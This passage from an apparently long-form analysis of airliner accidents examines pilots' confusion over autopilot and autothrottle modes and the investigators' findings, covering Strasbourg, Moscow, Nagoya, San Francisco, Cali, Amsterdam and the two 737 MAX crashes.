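The Commission of Investigation judged the two human errors "quite probable" and a malfunction "very improbable". Its figures support this ranking. Reported incidents suggested that crews made this kind of mode error, and took some time to notice it, about once in 100,000 flying hours. Investigators knew of only one panel that had corrupted a value, in 1.4 million flying hours. A corrupted value would also have had to match the digits of the briefed angle by chance. With a faulty mode button, however, the captain could have dialled 3.3 correctly and got 3,300 without any such coincidence.

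The two human errors have different implications for mode awareness. If the captain dialled a remembered number, he would have known which mode was active. Reading the annunciator would not have corrected him, because it would have shown the mode he expected.

### Why nobody caught it

The crew were preoccupied with their course because the aircraft had turned too tightly to line up with the approach. The co-pilot was telling the captain how to correct it while they also set the flaps and landing gear. The pilots had never met before that day. They said little to each other and left out most of the calls the airline required, including those for mode changes.

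The displays did little to correct a wrong belief about the mode. In the window, the numbers were three times as large as the letters naming the mode. The main flight display repeated the selected heading, speed and altitude, but not the selected vertical speed or angle. The flight director bars were centred because the aircraft was following their commands exactly, and centred bars normally mean all is well.

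The captain did respond to the rising speed, but he treated it as a separate problem and used the airbrakes, which fits the sensemaking account. The Commission also thought he had "almost total confidence" that the autopilot would do what he had asked. It inferred this partly from his failure to check, so Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to complacency as an explanation can be raised against it.

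If the captain did trust the autopilot that much, he trusted it selectively. He had put off moving to the A320 for as long as he could. Less than seven weeks before the accident, an A320 he was flying had increased its descent rate to 5,000 feet per minute as it approached its selected altitude, and he had overridden the autopilot. Air Inter and Airbus never explained why. The Commission thought that this had added to his doubts about his own ability on the aircraft, but that he could still rely completely on basic autopilot modes that resembled those on his earlier aircraft.

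According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a page on the accident, the display window was later changed to show a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300". This looks like a better remedy than another label on the annunciator, because a pilot has to look at the window to know when to stop turning the knob. It should catch both kinds of pilot error, including the one in which the pilot knows the mode. Still, the Commission could not show that the panel's layout had caused the accident.

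### Moscow, 1991: pushing against the autopilot

An airliner's tail has two kinds of surface for raising and lowering the nose. The elevators are hinged panels that respond to the control wheel. They sit at the back of the horizontal stabilizer, a much larger surface that tilts to balance the aircraft so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the wheel. Adjusting the stabilizer is called trimming, and the autopilot does this automatically. On the Airbus A310 and the closely related A300-600, the autopilot could trim against the pilot's inputs.

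On 11 February 1991, an A310 of the German airline Interflug was about to land at Moscow when a controller told the crew to go around because the runway was occupied. The crew pressed the go-around buttons and the autopilot began to climb. About 40 seconds later, the captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the control wheel forward, believing he had disconnected the autopilot. But it was still engaged and trimmed the stabilizer nose-up against his push.

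The autopilot disconnected when the aircraft reached its selected altitude, because the captain was still pushing on the control column. The pilots did not notice. With its engines at high thrust and its stabilizer set to raise the nose, the aircraft climbed almost vertically, stalled and dived. It did this four times in about six minutes before the crew regained control. They landed with none of the 109 people on board hurt.

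German investigators found no technical fault. They concluded that the pilots had not understood how the autopilot worked in go-around mode and did not know they had to press a button to disconnect it. Both pilots had most of their experience on the Ilyushin Il-18, an older propeller aircraft. In their A310, pushing the control wheel disconnected the autopilot at the selected altitude but not in go-around mode.

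In 1993 Airbus offered airlines a modification that made the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel. Airbus recommended the change but did not require it, and China Airlines had not yet modified the A300-600R that crashed at Nagoya the following year.

### Nagoya, 1994: a mode the crew knew about

The Nagoya crash, on 26 April 1994, killed 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) traces it to a lever that the first officer moved by accident while flying the approach by hand. The main steps were these:

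1. The first officer triggered the go-around lever. The flight director changed to go-around mode, thrust increased, and the aircraft rose above its approach path.
2. The crew engaged the autopilots with go-around mode still active, so the autopilots tried to climb.
3. The first officer kept pushing the wheel forward, on the captain's instructions, to get back down to the path. The stabilizer moved all the way to its nose-up limit.
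4. The crew continued the approach without realizing how far out of balance the aircraft was. As the wings met the air at a steeper angle, an automatic protection against stalling increased thrust, and the nose rose further.
5. The captain took over and tried to go around. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed.

The captain noticed go-around mode and warned the first officer about it three times, but the first officer did not disengage it. Better mode labels would therefore have helped the captain little, because the captain already knew which mode was active. The crew's failure to leave the mode resembles that of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study who did not know how to leave approach mode.

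The crew also could not tell from the mode what their pushing was doing to the stabilizer. The Accident Investigation Commission wrote that they carried on "unaware of the abnormal situation". For a time, the elevators and stabilizer worked against each other, so the aircraft could stay fairly near its intended path while it became harder to control. An imbalance also built up unnoticed in Norman's fuel leak, but at Nagoya the first officer was adding to the imbalance by pushing, as most people would if the nose were too high.

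This was a failure of directability as well as observability. The autopilot at Nagoya was too hard to redirect, since it kept commanding a climb against a sustained push, whereas the one in Palmer's case was too easy to redirect. Designers have to keep accidental touches from redirecting the autopilot while still letting pilots redirect it deliberately. The modification Airbus had offered addressed this problem without relying on the crew to know the rule.

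The Japanese investigators held the crew, the airline and the manufacturer responsible, citing pilot error, poor training and deficiencies in the design of the flight control computers, according to FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport*. They also concluded that the captain had made things worse by waiting too long to take over, according to *A306, vicinity Nagoya Japan, 1994*.

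### San Francisco, 2013: nothing was holding the speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain but new to the 777. The captain monitoring him was on his first flight as an instructor. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service.

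Lacagnina (2014), drawing on the investigation report, recounts in *Mismanaged Descent* that the aircraft was about 450 feet too high 5.4 nautical miles from the runway. The pilot flying set the altitude window to 3,000 feet for a possible go-around. To descend faster, he then selected flight level change, the 777's version of level change mode, in which the aircraft heads for the selected altitude. Because 3,000 feet was now above the aircraft, the thrust increased and the nose came up.

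The pilot reacted by disconnecting the autopilot, pulling the thrust levers back to idle and lowering the nose. Moving the levers put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves them where the pilot puts them. HOLD suits a normal descent in flight level change, because the engines can stay at idle while the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Flight 214 had been descending this way a few minutes earlier, with HOLD on the annunciator and the autopilot holding 210 knots. Now the annunciator showed HOLD again, but the autopilot was off, so neither it nor the autothrottle was controlling speed.

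| Point in the approach | What the crew did or believed | What was happening | What showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After passing 5.4 miles | Pilot flying selected flight level change to descend faster | Aircraft began to climb toward 3,000 feet | Rising nose; altitude window |
| Shortly afterwards | He disconnected the autopilot and closed the thrust levers | Autothrottle changed to HOLD | HOLD on the annunciator |
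| 500 feet | Both pilots continued the landing | Speed was correct at 137 knots but falling fast | Levers at idle; descent of 1,200 feet per minute |
| About 200 feet | Monitoring pilot said "It's low"; pilot flying raised the nose | Speed was about 130 knots and still falling | Four red lights beside the runway; airspeed display |
| About 90 feet | Monitoring pilot called "speed" and pushed the levers forward | Speed was between 110 and 114 knots | Low-speed warning, which had begun at 120 knots |
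| 39 feet | Crew tried to go around | Speed was 103 knots, too slow to climb away | Stall warning |

The crew noticed the low speed and low path at about 200 feet, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit had noticed the change to HOLD. The pilot flying wrongly believed the autothrottle was "always working" and would maintain the selected speed. The monitoring captain, who was supposed to catch the other pilot's errors, told investigators that he had also assumed it was holding 137 knots, according to ATW's *NTSB*.

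At 500 feet the airspeed happened to match the target exactly, so a quick glance would have confirmed the crew's belief. To know that something was wrong, a pilot needed to notice that the airspeed was falling or that the engines were still at idle. Engine fan speed was 24% of its reference value, when it should have been about 56%.

The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. With the autopilot off, switching off both pilots' flight directors resets the autothrottle to its speed mode. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The crew followed this habit only loosely, and *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that the two switches were never off at the same moment. If they had been, the autothrottle would have maintained 137 knots. Boeing's 777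 manuals did not mention the habit.

### How the NTSB divided the cause

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) lists four crew errors as the probable cause. The crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, the crew did not monitor airspeed adequately, and they were late to go around. The report lists training and design only as contributing factors, along with fatigue, poor communication between the pilots and inadequate supervision by the instructor. The NTSB found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately, made a mode error more likely.

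The NTSB counted the unintended loss of speed control among the Asiana crew's errors, but attributed it to the pilot's faulty mental model. Other Asiana pilots and instructors had similar misunderstandings. When many pilots trained on the same system share a wrong belief, the training or the design is a better explanation than one pilot's carelessness. The crew were still responsible for managing the descent, and they could have gone around regardless of the autothrottle's mode.

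The board's recommendations gave more weight to design than its statement of cause did. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA for better 777 training, a special review of how the 777's automatic systems control airspeed, and requirements for alerts suited to the phase of flight. The aircraft's low-speed warning was meant for cruise, where a crew has much more time and height to recover. A pilot who has only seen the stall protection work could easily conclude that it always does. The NTSB also wanted Boeing's demonstration of that protection to include the situations in which the autothrottle does not protect against low speed.

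### Boeing and Asiana disagree

Boeing said the crew alone were at fault and would have avoided the accident by abandoning the landing, as Asiana's procedures required. In its submission to the NTSB, quoted in Claims Journal (2014), the company stated that all the aircraft's systems "were functioning as expected" and did not contribute. Roger Cox, a senior NTSB investigator on the case, has explained that HOLD exists so that pilots can make a temporary thrust adjustment by moving the levers, whereas on older aircraft they had to disengage the autothrottle.

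Asiana accepted that its crew's failure to monitor speed and go around was the likely cause, but it also blamed the design. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, the airline argued that the autothrottle should have maintained a safe speed even in HOLD, and that the pilots had reasonably expected it to. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

Asiana overstated one part of its case when it said, as KQED also reported, that there was no indication the autothrottle had stopped maintaining the set speed. The annunciator had changed to HOLD. However, that label describes only what the autothrottle is doing with the thrust levers, so the pilot has to work out that nothing is controlling speed. The display had also shown HOLD earlier in the descent, when the speed was under control.

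Boeing and Asiana mostly agreed about what happened, but disputed whether a system that works as designed can contribute to an accident. Woods and Sarter raised the same question about designers' responses to automation surprises. Boeing's argument explains well how the crew could have avoided the crash, but does little to explain why they thought the autothrottle would keep them flying fast enough. The NTSB's findings about other pilots favour Asiana on the second point.

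### Surprises that began with a pilot's own action

Each of these three accidents began with a pilot's action rather than a strictly uncommanded mode change. The Strasbourg captain set the descent himself, the Nagoya first officer moved the go-around lever, and the change to HOLD at San Francisco followed directly from closing the thrust levers. Only the Nagoya action was purely accidental, and the captain there recognized the resulting mode.

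This is consistent with the three-condition account, which allows for surprises that pilots trigger themselves. But it suggests that a display that highlights only the changes the system makes by itself would miss an important class of errors. A pilot who has just made an input may need to see its effect as much as a pilot who has done nothing. The eye-tracking experiments support this, since pilots often failed to check modes they had selected themselves.

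### What accident reports can show

Accident investigators can reconstruct how something went wrong in more detail than a survey can. At Strasbourg, they decoded part of the flight data by photographing the magnetic patterns on a tape through a layer of garnet and measuring the gaps by hand. They then worked out the aircraft's path second by second and tested possible faults against it. This reconstruction shows how one wrong number could lead to a crash, but not why the number was wrong.

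The crew's beliefs are harder to establish. Both Strasbourg pilots died, so the Commission had to infer what they believed from what they did and said. It argued, for example, that they were unlikely to have deliberately changed from the briefed angle mode to vertical speed, because neither pilot mentioned doing so. But it also found that they left out most of their required calls and hardly talked to each other, so their silence is weak evidence that the captain had not changed his mind.

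The Asiana pilots survived and could describe what they had believed, which is better evidence than investigators have when a crew dies. But the pilots gave their accounts after learning what the autothrottle had done, and both they and the airline had an interest in what the investigation concluded. The NTSB also had no eye-tracking data to show why nobody noticed that the autothrottle was in HOLD mode. It explained the lapse by citing research that pilots often overlook mode changes, so its report does not independently confirm that research, although the accident does show how serious an overlooked mode can be.

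Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened, affects readers of accident reports as well as investigators. A timeline lists, in order, only the few indications that turned out to matter. The Strasbourg crew saw the amber needle among many other displays while they were correcting their course and preparing to land, and they did not know there was anything to find. The Commission warned that its understanding, after nearly two years of study, might differ substantially from what was available at the time.

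Hindsight can distort judgments of the Asiana crew's decision to continue the approach at 500 feet. The approach did not meet the airline's criteria, so the crew should have gone around, and after the crash the decision looks reckless. But it was not unusual. The NTSB cited industry figures showing that crews continue about 97% of such approaches to a landing.

A ground proximity warning system might have prevented the crash, though hindsight can make that seem more certain than it was. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with these systems. In a simulation, one would have given a useful warning about 18 seconds before the aircraft hit the mountain. Trained crews took five or six seconds on average to react, and the autopilot would have needed about seven more to stop the descent. On those figures, the crew would have had about five seconds to spare.

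The Commission called it simplistic to apply this calculation to a particular crew. The type of warning system then available would have given two false alarms before the real one on the same approach at the same speeds. A crew taught to expect false alarms there would very probably have ignored the real one too. If the airline had changed the approach speeds to prevent false alarms and trained its crews to climb at every warning, the pilots would very probably have reacted in time. The benefit therefore depended on how the airline used the system, and the Commission was confident only that such systems reduce crashes overall.

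Accident reports are also little help in judging how often an error occurs, because they leave out crews who made the same error and recovered. The Commission based its estimate of one persistent mode error per 100,000 flying hours on other reported incidents, and it warned that such reporting always understates the true rate. A320s had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, so the estimate implies that about 14 crews had confused the two modes and not noticed for some time. In two of the incidents the Commission examined, the crew realized they were in the wrong descent mode only when the ground proximity warning sounded.

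## Accidents in which the flight system had wrong data or a function the crew did not know

The crews at Strasbourg, Nagoya and San Francisco had trouble with modes that the annunciator displayed and that pilots could, in principle, learn about. Four other crashes are harder to explain that way. Near Cali in 1995, the crew and the flight computer used the same letter for different radio beacons. Near Amsterdam in 2009, a faulty altimeter gave the autothrottle a false height. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor triggered a function that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual.

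### Cali, 1995: two beacons called R

On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami hit a mountain while descending toward Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. Cali's airport lies in a long, narrow valley with mountains up to 14,000 feet high on both sides. It had no approach radar, so the controller depended on the pilots to report their position.

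The crew had planned to land on runway 01, and the FMS held the approach to it. Five minutes before the crash, the controller offered them runway 19, the same strip in the opposite direction, which they could reach by flying straight in from the north. They agreed to it in a four-second exchange. The new approach started at the Tulua beacon and led down the valley to the Rozo beacon, about two miles from the runway.

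The table follows Aeronautica Civil's *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian investigation, with times in local time.

| Time | What the crew did | What the aircraft and its computer did | What the crew could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:35:28 | Captain said he had entered a course direct to the Cali beacon | Deleted every waypoint before Cali, including Tulua | Tulua missing from the route on the map |
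| 21:36:38 | Agreed to land on runway 19 | Still held the approach to runway 01 | The old approach in the FMS pages |
| About 21:37 | One pilot entered "R" for Rozo | Turned left after passing Tulua and flew east for about a minute, still descending | Route line pointing east-northeast |
| 21:38:49 | First officer asked where they were | Continued east | The same line |
| From 21:39:30 | Decided to turn right; kept looking for Tulua | Turned right | Nothing to show that Tulua was behind them |
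| 21:40:56 | Captain suggested going direct to Rozo | Flew southwest, with a ridge between it and the runway | A map without terrain |
| 21:41:15 | First officer applied full power and pulled up | Climbed with its speedbrakes still extended | Voice warning of terrain |
| 21:41:28 | | Voice recording ended | |

The approach chart identified the Rozo beacon as R. But the Colombian government had also given the letter R, and the same radio frequency, to the Romeo beacon near Bogotá. Jeppesen Sanderson supplied both the charts and the computer's navigation database, and the database followed an industry standard that did not allow two such beacons in one country to share an identifier. In the database, Jeppesen gave R to Romeo because Bogotá is the larger city, and stored Rozo under its full name.

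A pilot who typed R therefore got a list of 12 beacons, nearest first, with Romeo at the top and Rozo missing. Picking the top entry is usually sensible. By the database coordinates, Rozo was about 31 nautical miles from Tulua and Romeo about 132, so if the list had included every beacon marked R on a chart, Rozo would have come first and picking the top entry would have been correct.

Other names differed too. Two points on the approach that the chart called D-21 and D-16 were CF19 and FF19 in the computer.

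Investigators know what the crew entered because one circuit card from the flight computer survived the crash. They installed it in a working computer and read out the route, which contained R, with Romeo's coordinates. After the approach to runway 01, the route also contained the beacon the crew wanted, under its other name, ROZO, apparently as the place to hold if they abandoned that landing.

### How Tulua disappeared

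The crew had lost track of Tulua before anyone typed "R". The controller had cleared them to the Cali beacon and asked them to report passing Tulua on the way. The captain took this as permission to fly directly to Cali and entered a "direct to" command.

The computer removed the points in between because it was programmed to treat them as no longer needed after that command. The FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, a page on the accident, lists Rozo as well as Tulua among the points that disappeared from the displayed path. Boeing had already developed software that kept such points on the display, but this aircraft did not have it.

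The crew passed Tulua without realising it. When the captain tried to find it again through the FMS, it was behind the aircraft, where the map showed beacons only if a pilot asked for them. Aeronautica Civil thought he probably blamed his own handling of the computer and expected to fix the problem by trying again. Pilots learned in training that an FMS either works or fails completely, and this one was clearly working.

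The controller had clues that something was wrong. When the captain asked whether to go to Tulua and then fly the Rozo arrival, the aircraft was 38 miles from Cali. Tulua was 43 miles from Cali, so the crew would have had to turn back. The controller later told investigators that the request made no sense to him, but he did not have enough English to say so. Instead, he repeated the clearance and asked the crew for their distance.

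### Would knowing the mode have helped at Cali?

Mode awareness would have helped this crew little. The aircraft was following the route in its computer, as they intended, but the mode label did not show that the route led to the wrong beacon. They needed to check which beacon the letter R referred to.

The pilots could have checked the entry on the map. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed white line appeared pointing east-northeast, and it turned solid magenta once they executed the command. American required its pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's agreement before executing a change of route. Either check would probably have exposed the error, since the runway lay to the south. Aeronautica Civil blamed the skipped checks mainly on time pressure the pilots had put on themselves.

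All four probable causes in the report concern the crew. The deletion of waypoints and the mismatched names appear only as contributing factors, much as the NTSB treated the autothrottle in its report on San Francisco. But in its recommendations, Aeronautica Civil asked the FAA to require that manufacturers keep intermediate points on the display and to make charts and databases match.

It also had reason to doubt that more training would be enough. In 1992 a Thai Airways Airbus hit a mountain near Kathmandu while its pilots were trying to understand their FMS. American had used that accident in a course taken by more than 95% of its pilots, and had begun telling them to use paper charts if the computer confused them. The Cali crew had probably taken the course. They knew the lesson in some sense but did not see that it applied to them, which is close to what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge.

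The crew had extended the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend, and forgot to retract them when they began to climb in the last seconds of the flight. If they had retracted them one second after starting the climb, the aircraft could have been 150 feet above the point where it first hit the trees. The 757 did not retract the speedbrakes automatically when pilots applied full power, and it had few indications that they were still out.

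### Amsterdam, 2009: a landing at 2,000 feet

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer, who was new to the 737, was flying the aircraft under the captain's instruction. A third pilot sat behind them to watch for mistakes.

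The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by bouncing a radio signal off it. The left one read minus 8 feet but did not flag the reading as faulty, so the autothrottle, which normally takes its height from the left altimeter, kept using it. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was working.

This timeline uses local time and is based on the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) and a study the Board commissioned from Sidney Dekker.

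| Time | What the crew did | What the aircraft did | What showed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10:15 | Captain said "radio altimeter" | Sounded the landing gear warning at over 8,000 feet | Minus 8 feet on the captain's display |
| 10:24:13 | Selected vertical speed mode to start down from 2,000 feet | Autothrottle closed the thrust levers | RETARD on the annunciator |
| 10:24:36 | Third pilot mentioned the altimeter failure; captain acknowledged it | Descended with the engines at idle | The same label |
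| 10:24:46 | Captain was talking to the tower | Joined the beam to the runway at about 1,300 feet | The same label |
| About 10:25:10 | Selected landing flaps, then a speed of 144 knots | Slowed toward 144 knots | Levers still at idle |
| 10:25:23 | Read the landing checklist | Slowed below 144 knots at 750 feet | Airspeed; rising nose |
| 10:25:47 | Pushed the levers about halfway forward | Autothrottle pulled them back to idle | Shaking control column, at 107 knots and 460 feet |
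| 10:25:56 | Applied full thrust | Had already stalled, with about 350 feet left | |
| 10:26:02 | | Hit the ground | |

The autothrottle was in a mode called retard flare, which closes the thrust levers just before touchdown. It normally becomes active below 27 feet with the flaps set for landing. The false reading had met the height condition throughout the approach, and the crew had set enough flap about 25 seconds before starting down. The mode cannot become active while the aircraft is holding an altitude, so the crew unknowingly allowed it to activate when they selected vertical speed mode to leave 2,000 feet.

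In this mode the autothrottle does not maintain the selected speed. Meanwhile, the autopilot was following the beam, which required it to keep raising the nose as the speed fell. The two systems were working against each other, as the autopilot and the first officer had at Nagoya.

### Why RETARD looked right

The crew needed to lose height and speed together because the controller had turned them toward the runway so close in that they joined its centreline above the normal descent path. About a second after they asked for a descent, the thrust levers moved to idle, where the crew would have put them themselves.

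The RETARD label also fitted what the crew expected. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, points out that the 737 uses this word for two modes. The one not active in the accident, retard descent, closes the levers at the start of some descents, after which the autothrottle can again guard against low speed. The crew had seen this harmless version about five minutes earlier, when the first officer used level change mode. The San Francisco crew had likewise seen the HOLD label earlier in their flight, when it was harmless.

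The crew could have told the modes apart, but only with difficulty. After a pilot selects vertical speed mode, the thrust label should be MCP SPD, so a pilot who remembered this would have known that RETARD was wrong. Dekker thought a first officer on only his 17th training flight with passengers was unlikely to recall it. The missing FLARE label was another clue, because it would also have appeared in a real automatic landing. It stayed off because it depended on the computer with the correct height.

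For 70 seconds the aircraft did what the crew wanted, but then it kept slowing down when it should have stopped. Dekker calls this a non-event, because to notice it the pilots had to see that an expected change had not happened. In the 24 seconds between that point and the stall warning, the speed fell by about 37 knots, and the pilots spent most of that time on the landing checklist.

### The Safety Board and Dekker

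Dekker and the Dutch Safety Board both found that nothing in the pilots' manuals or training explained that a fault in the left altimeter could affect the autothrottle while the right autopilot was flying. Both describe the accident as an automation surprise and accept that the first 70 seconds gave the crew little reason to worry. Dekker did his study for the Board, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

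Accounts of the accident differ over the crew's part in it. The Board concluded that the aircraft stalled because the crew failed to monitor its speed and pitch and did not carry out the recovery correctly. It also stressed that Turkish Airlines required crews in poor visibility to finish their preparations by 1,000 feet or abandon the landing. At that height this crew still had to set the final flaps and read the checklist, and the Board described them as working under pressure.

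Dekker found no persuasive evidence that the approach was rushed. The crew had lowered the landing gear early because they saw they would be high, and they had permission to land. He also found no sign in the voice recording that the pilots had stopped working together properly. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737, and the airline's training at least matched the industry's standard. If that experience and training did not protect the crew, Dekker argued, few airlines could assume that their own crews were safe from the same problem.

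The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An approach can break the 1,000-foot rule without being rushed. If the crew had obeyed the rule, they would very probably have lived, without needing to understand the altimeter. The rule is therefore a good one, but breaking it doesn't explain why three pilots failed to see the speed falling. Dekker explains that better, although his explanation is strongest for the first 70 seconds. The Board used much of the same research and still wrote that it was not clear why nobody noticed during the last 25 seconds.

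Dekker's account is weaker where he suggests that the crew may have used the right autopilot deliberately, to keep the faulty altimeter out of the approach. In his list of findings, this possibility became what the crew "would have believed". But the right autopilot was also the normal choice when the first officer was flying from the right-hand seat. About a minute before the descent, the crew also tried to switch on the left autopilot, whose computer used the faulty altimeter. This was standard procedure at Turkish Airlines, but it would be odd for a crew trying to isolate that altimeter. They may have considered the fault unimportant.

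The crew's attempt to recover showed that they still knew little about the autothrottle. When the first officer pushed the levers forward, the captain took over the controls, probably interrupting him, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back. The crew switched the autothrottle off about three seconds after the warning but did not apply full thrust for another six seconds. The first officer had recently practised stall recovery while qualifying on the 737. The rules did not require captains to practise it again after qualifying, and the Board recommended that they should.

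### A fault that Boeing had already reviewed

Data from this aircraft showed 148 earlier false radio heights in 1,143 flights over ten months, but pilots had reported only a few. Retard flare mode had also activated too early on two recent flights. Both crews landed safely. They did not report the fault because they could not reproduce it on the ground or it did not return on the next flight.

In 2004 a Boeing safety board had discussed two cases in which the same mode became active at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to step in. That year it also added a rule to a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure, saying that if a radio altimeter is not working, the associated autopilot or autothrottle must not be used for the approach. The rule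 did not cover an altimeter that failed in flight, and the manuals that pilots use in the air did not mention it.

Boeing told the Safety Board that a checklist for pilots has to start from a fault they can readily identify, and that this fault triggered no alert. That is a fair point about checklists, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2004 conclusion, because Boeing was conceding that pilots would have no direct sign of the cause. The Board thought Boeing should have sent pilots a bulletin.

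From 2006, Boeing's newer aircraft had autothrottle software that compared the two altimeters' readings and prevented retard flare mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had another manufacturer's autothrottle and could not use this software.

Better mode awareness, in the full sense of the term, would have been enough here. A pilot who realised that the autothrottle was in its landing mode at 2,000 feet could have switched it off without knowing why it was in that mode. But a pilot could not have learned this from the annunciator alone, because its label was accurate but had two possible meanings. Separate labels would have helped a pilot who looked, but pilots in simulators often missed mode changes or misread their significance, so comparing the two altimeters looks like the more dependable fix. Dekker made a similar objection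 to Boeing's advice after the crash, which in his view amounted to telling pilots to watch the machine more closely while leaving in place a single fault that could defeat it.

### 737 MAX: a function missing from the manual

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose is high relative to the airflow, the lift they add makes the control column feel too light. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the stabilizer to push the nose down. MCAS operates only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up.

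As first built, MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. A single activation could move the stabilizer about 2.5 degrees in roughly ten seconds, four times as far as in Boeing's original design. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds after the pilot released them if the sensor still gave a high reading. Pulling back on the column, which stopped the stabilizer from trimming nose-down on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

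Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that pilots would hardly ever encounter it in normal flight. The FAA agreed. Some FAA officials still believed that MCAS worked only at high speed, although Boeing had by then extended it to low speeds.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report that the left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had fitted the sensor the day before, and a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it.

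| Time | What the crew did | What the aircraft did | What the crew could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:20 | Took off from Jakarta | Gave a false stall warning | Shaking column; airspeed and altitude readings that disagreed |
| About 06:22 | Retracted the flaps, trimmed nose-up, then extended the flaps again | MCAS trimmed nose-down, then stopped | Trim wheel turning; heavier column |
| About 06:25 | Retracted the flaps again | MCAS started again | The same |
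| Next six minutes | Captain trimmed back more than 20 times while the first officer searched the checklists | MCAS repeatedly trimmed nose-down | The same |
| Last minute or so | Captain handed over to the first officer, who trimmed back less each time | Nose dropped further | Column too heavy to hold |
| 06:32 | | Hit the sea | |

The captain was managing the aircraft well enough until he handed it over. Extending the flaps had stopped MCAS for a while, but the manual did not connect the flaps with the trim, so the crew had no reason to keep them extended.

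Another Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before and landed safely. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit with them. After the stabilizer trimmed nose-down several times, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They knew no more about MCAS than the next day's crew did. The captain afterwards reported the faulty speed and altitude readings to the mechanics, but did not mention the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches.

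Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The times below come from the preliminary report Ethiopian investigators published that April.

| Time | What the crew did | What the aircraft did | What the crew could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:38:44 | Climbed after takeoff | Left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees; the right one read about 15 | Shaking column; disagreeing instruments |
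| 08:40:00 | Had just retracted the flaps; the autopilot was off | MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds | Trim wheel turning; ground proximity warning |
| 08:40:20 | Had trimmed back slightly | MCAS trimmed nose-down again | The same |
| 08:40:35 | First officer called for the cutout switches; captain agreed | A third MCAS command had no effect | Trim wheel still |
| 08:41:46 | First officer tried to trim by hand and could not | Kept accelerating at takeoff thrust | Overspeed warning |
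| 08:43:11 | Trimmed nose-up electrically, twice and briefly | Stabilizer moved, so the motor was connected again | Trim wheel turning |
| 08:43:20 | Pulled on the columns together | MCAS trimmed nose-down for about five seconds | Nose dropping into a steep dive |

### What pilots learned between the crashes

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabilizer trim nose-down for up to ten seconds at a time, and that the trimming could start again five seconds after a pilot corrected it. Boeing directed pilots to the existing runaway-stabilizer checklist, which includes the cutout switches. The FAA made this guidance mandatory the next day. Neither Boeing nor the FAA used the name MCAS in these documents. Boeing named and described the function in a message to airlines on 10 November.

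In December the FAA estimated that, without a design change, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying and relied on the bulletin to reduce the risk while Boeing worked on new software.

The Ethiopian crew took the main step in that guidance within 35 seconds of the first activation, but by then the stabilizer was far out of position. The bulletin mentioned only in a note that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the load on the column before using the cutout switches. Once the motor was off, the crew had to turn a wheel by hand against the force of the air on the stabilizer, and that force grew as the aircraft accelerated. They apparently reconnected the motor because they could not turn the wheel, and this also reconnected MCAS.

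Investigators still disagree about how much the crew could have done. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report, in 2022. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, agreed about MCAS but objected that the report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at takeoff thrust. The trim wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. But the crew also had a stall warning, and the natural response to that is to keep the power on.

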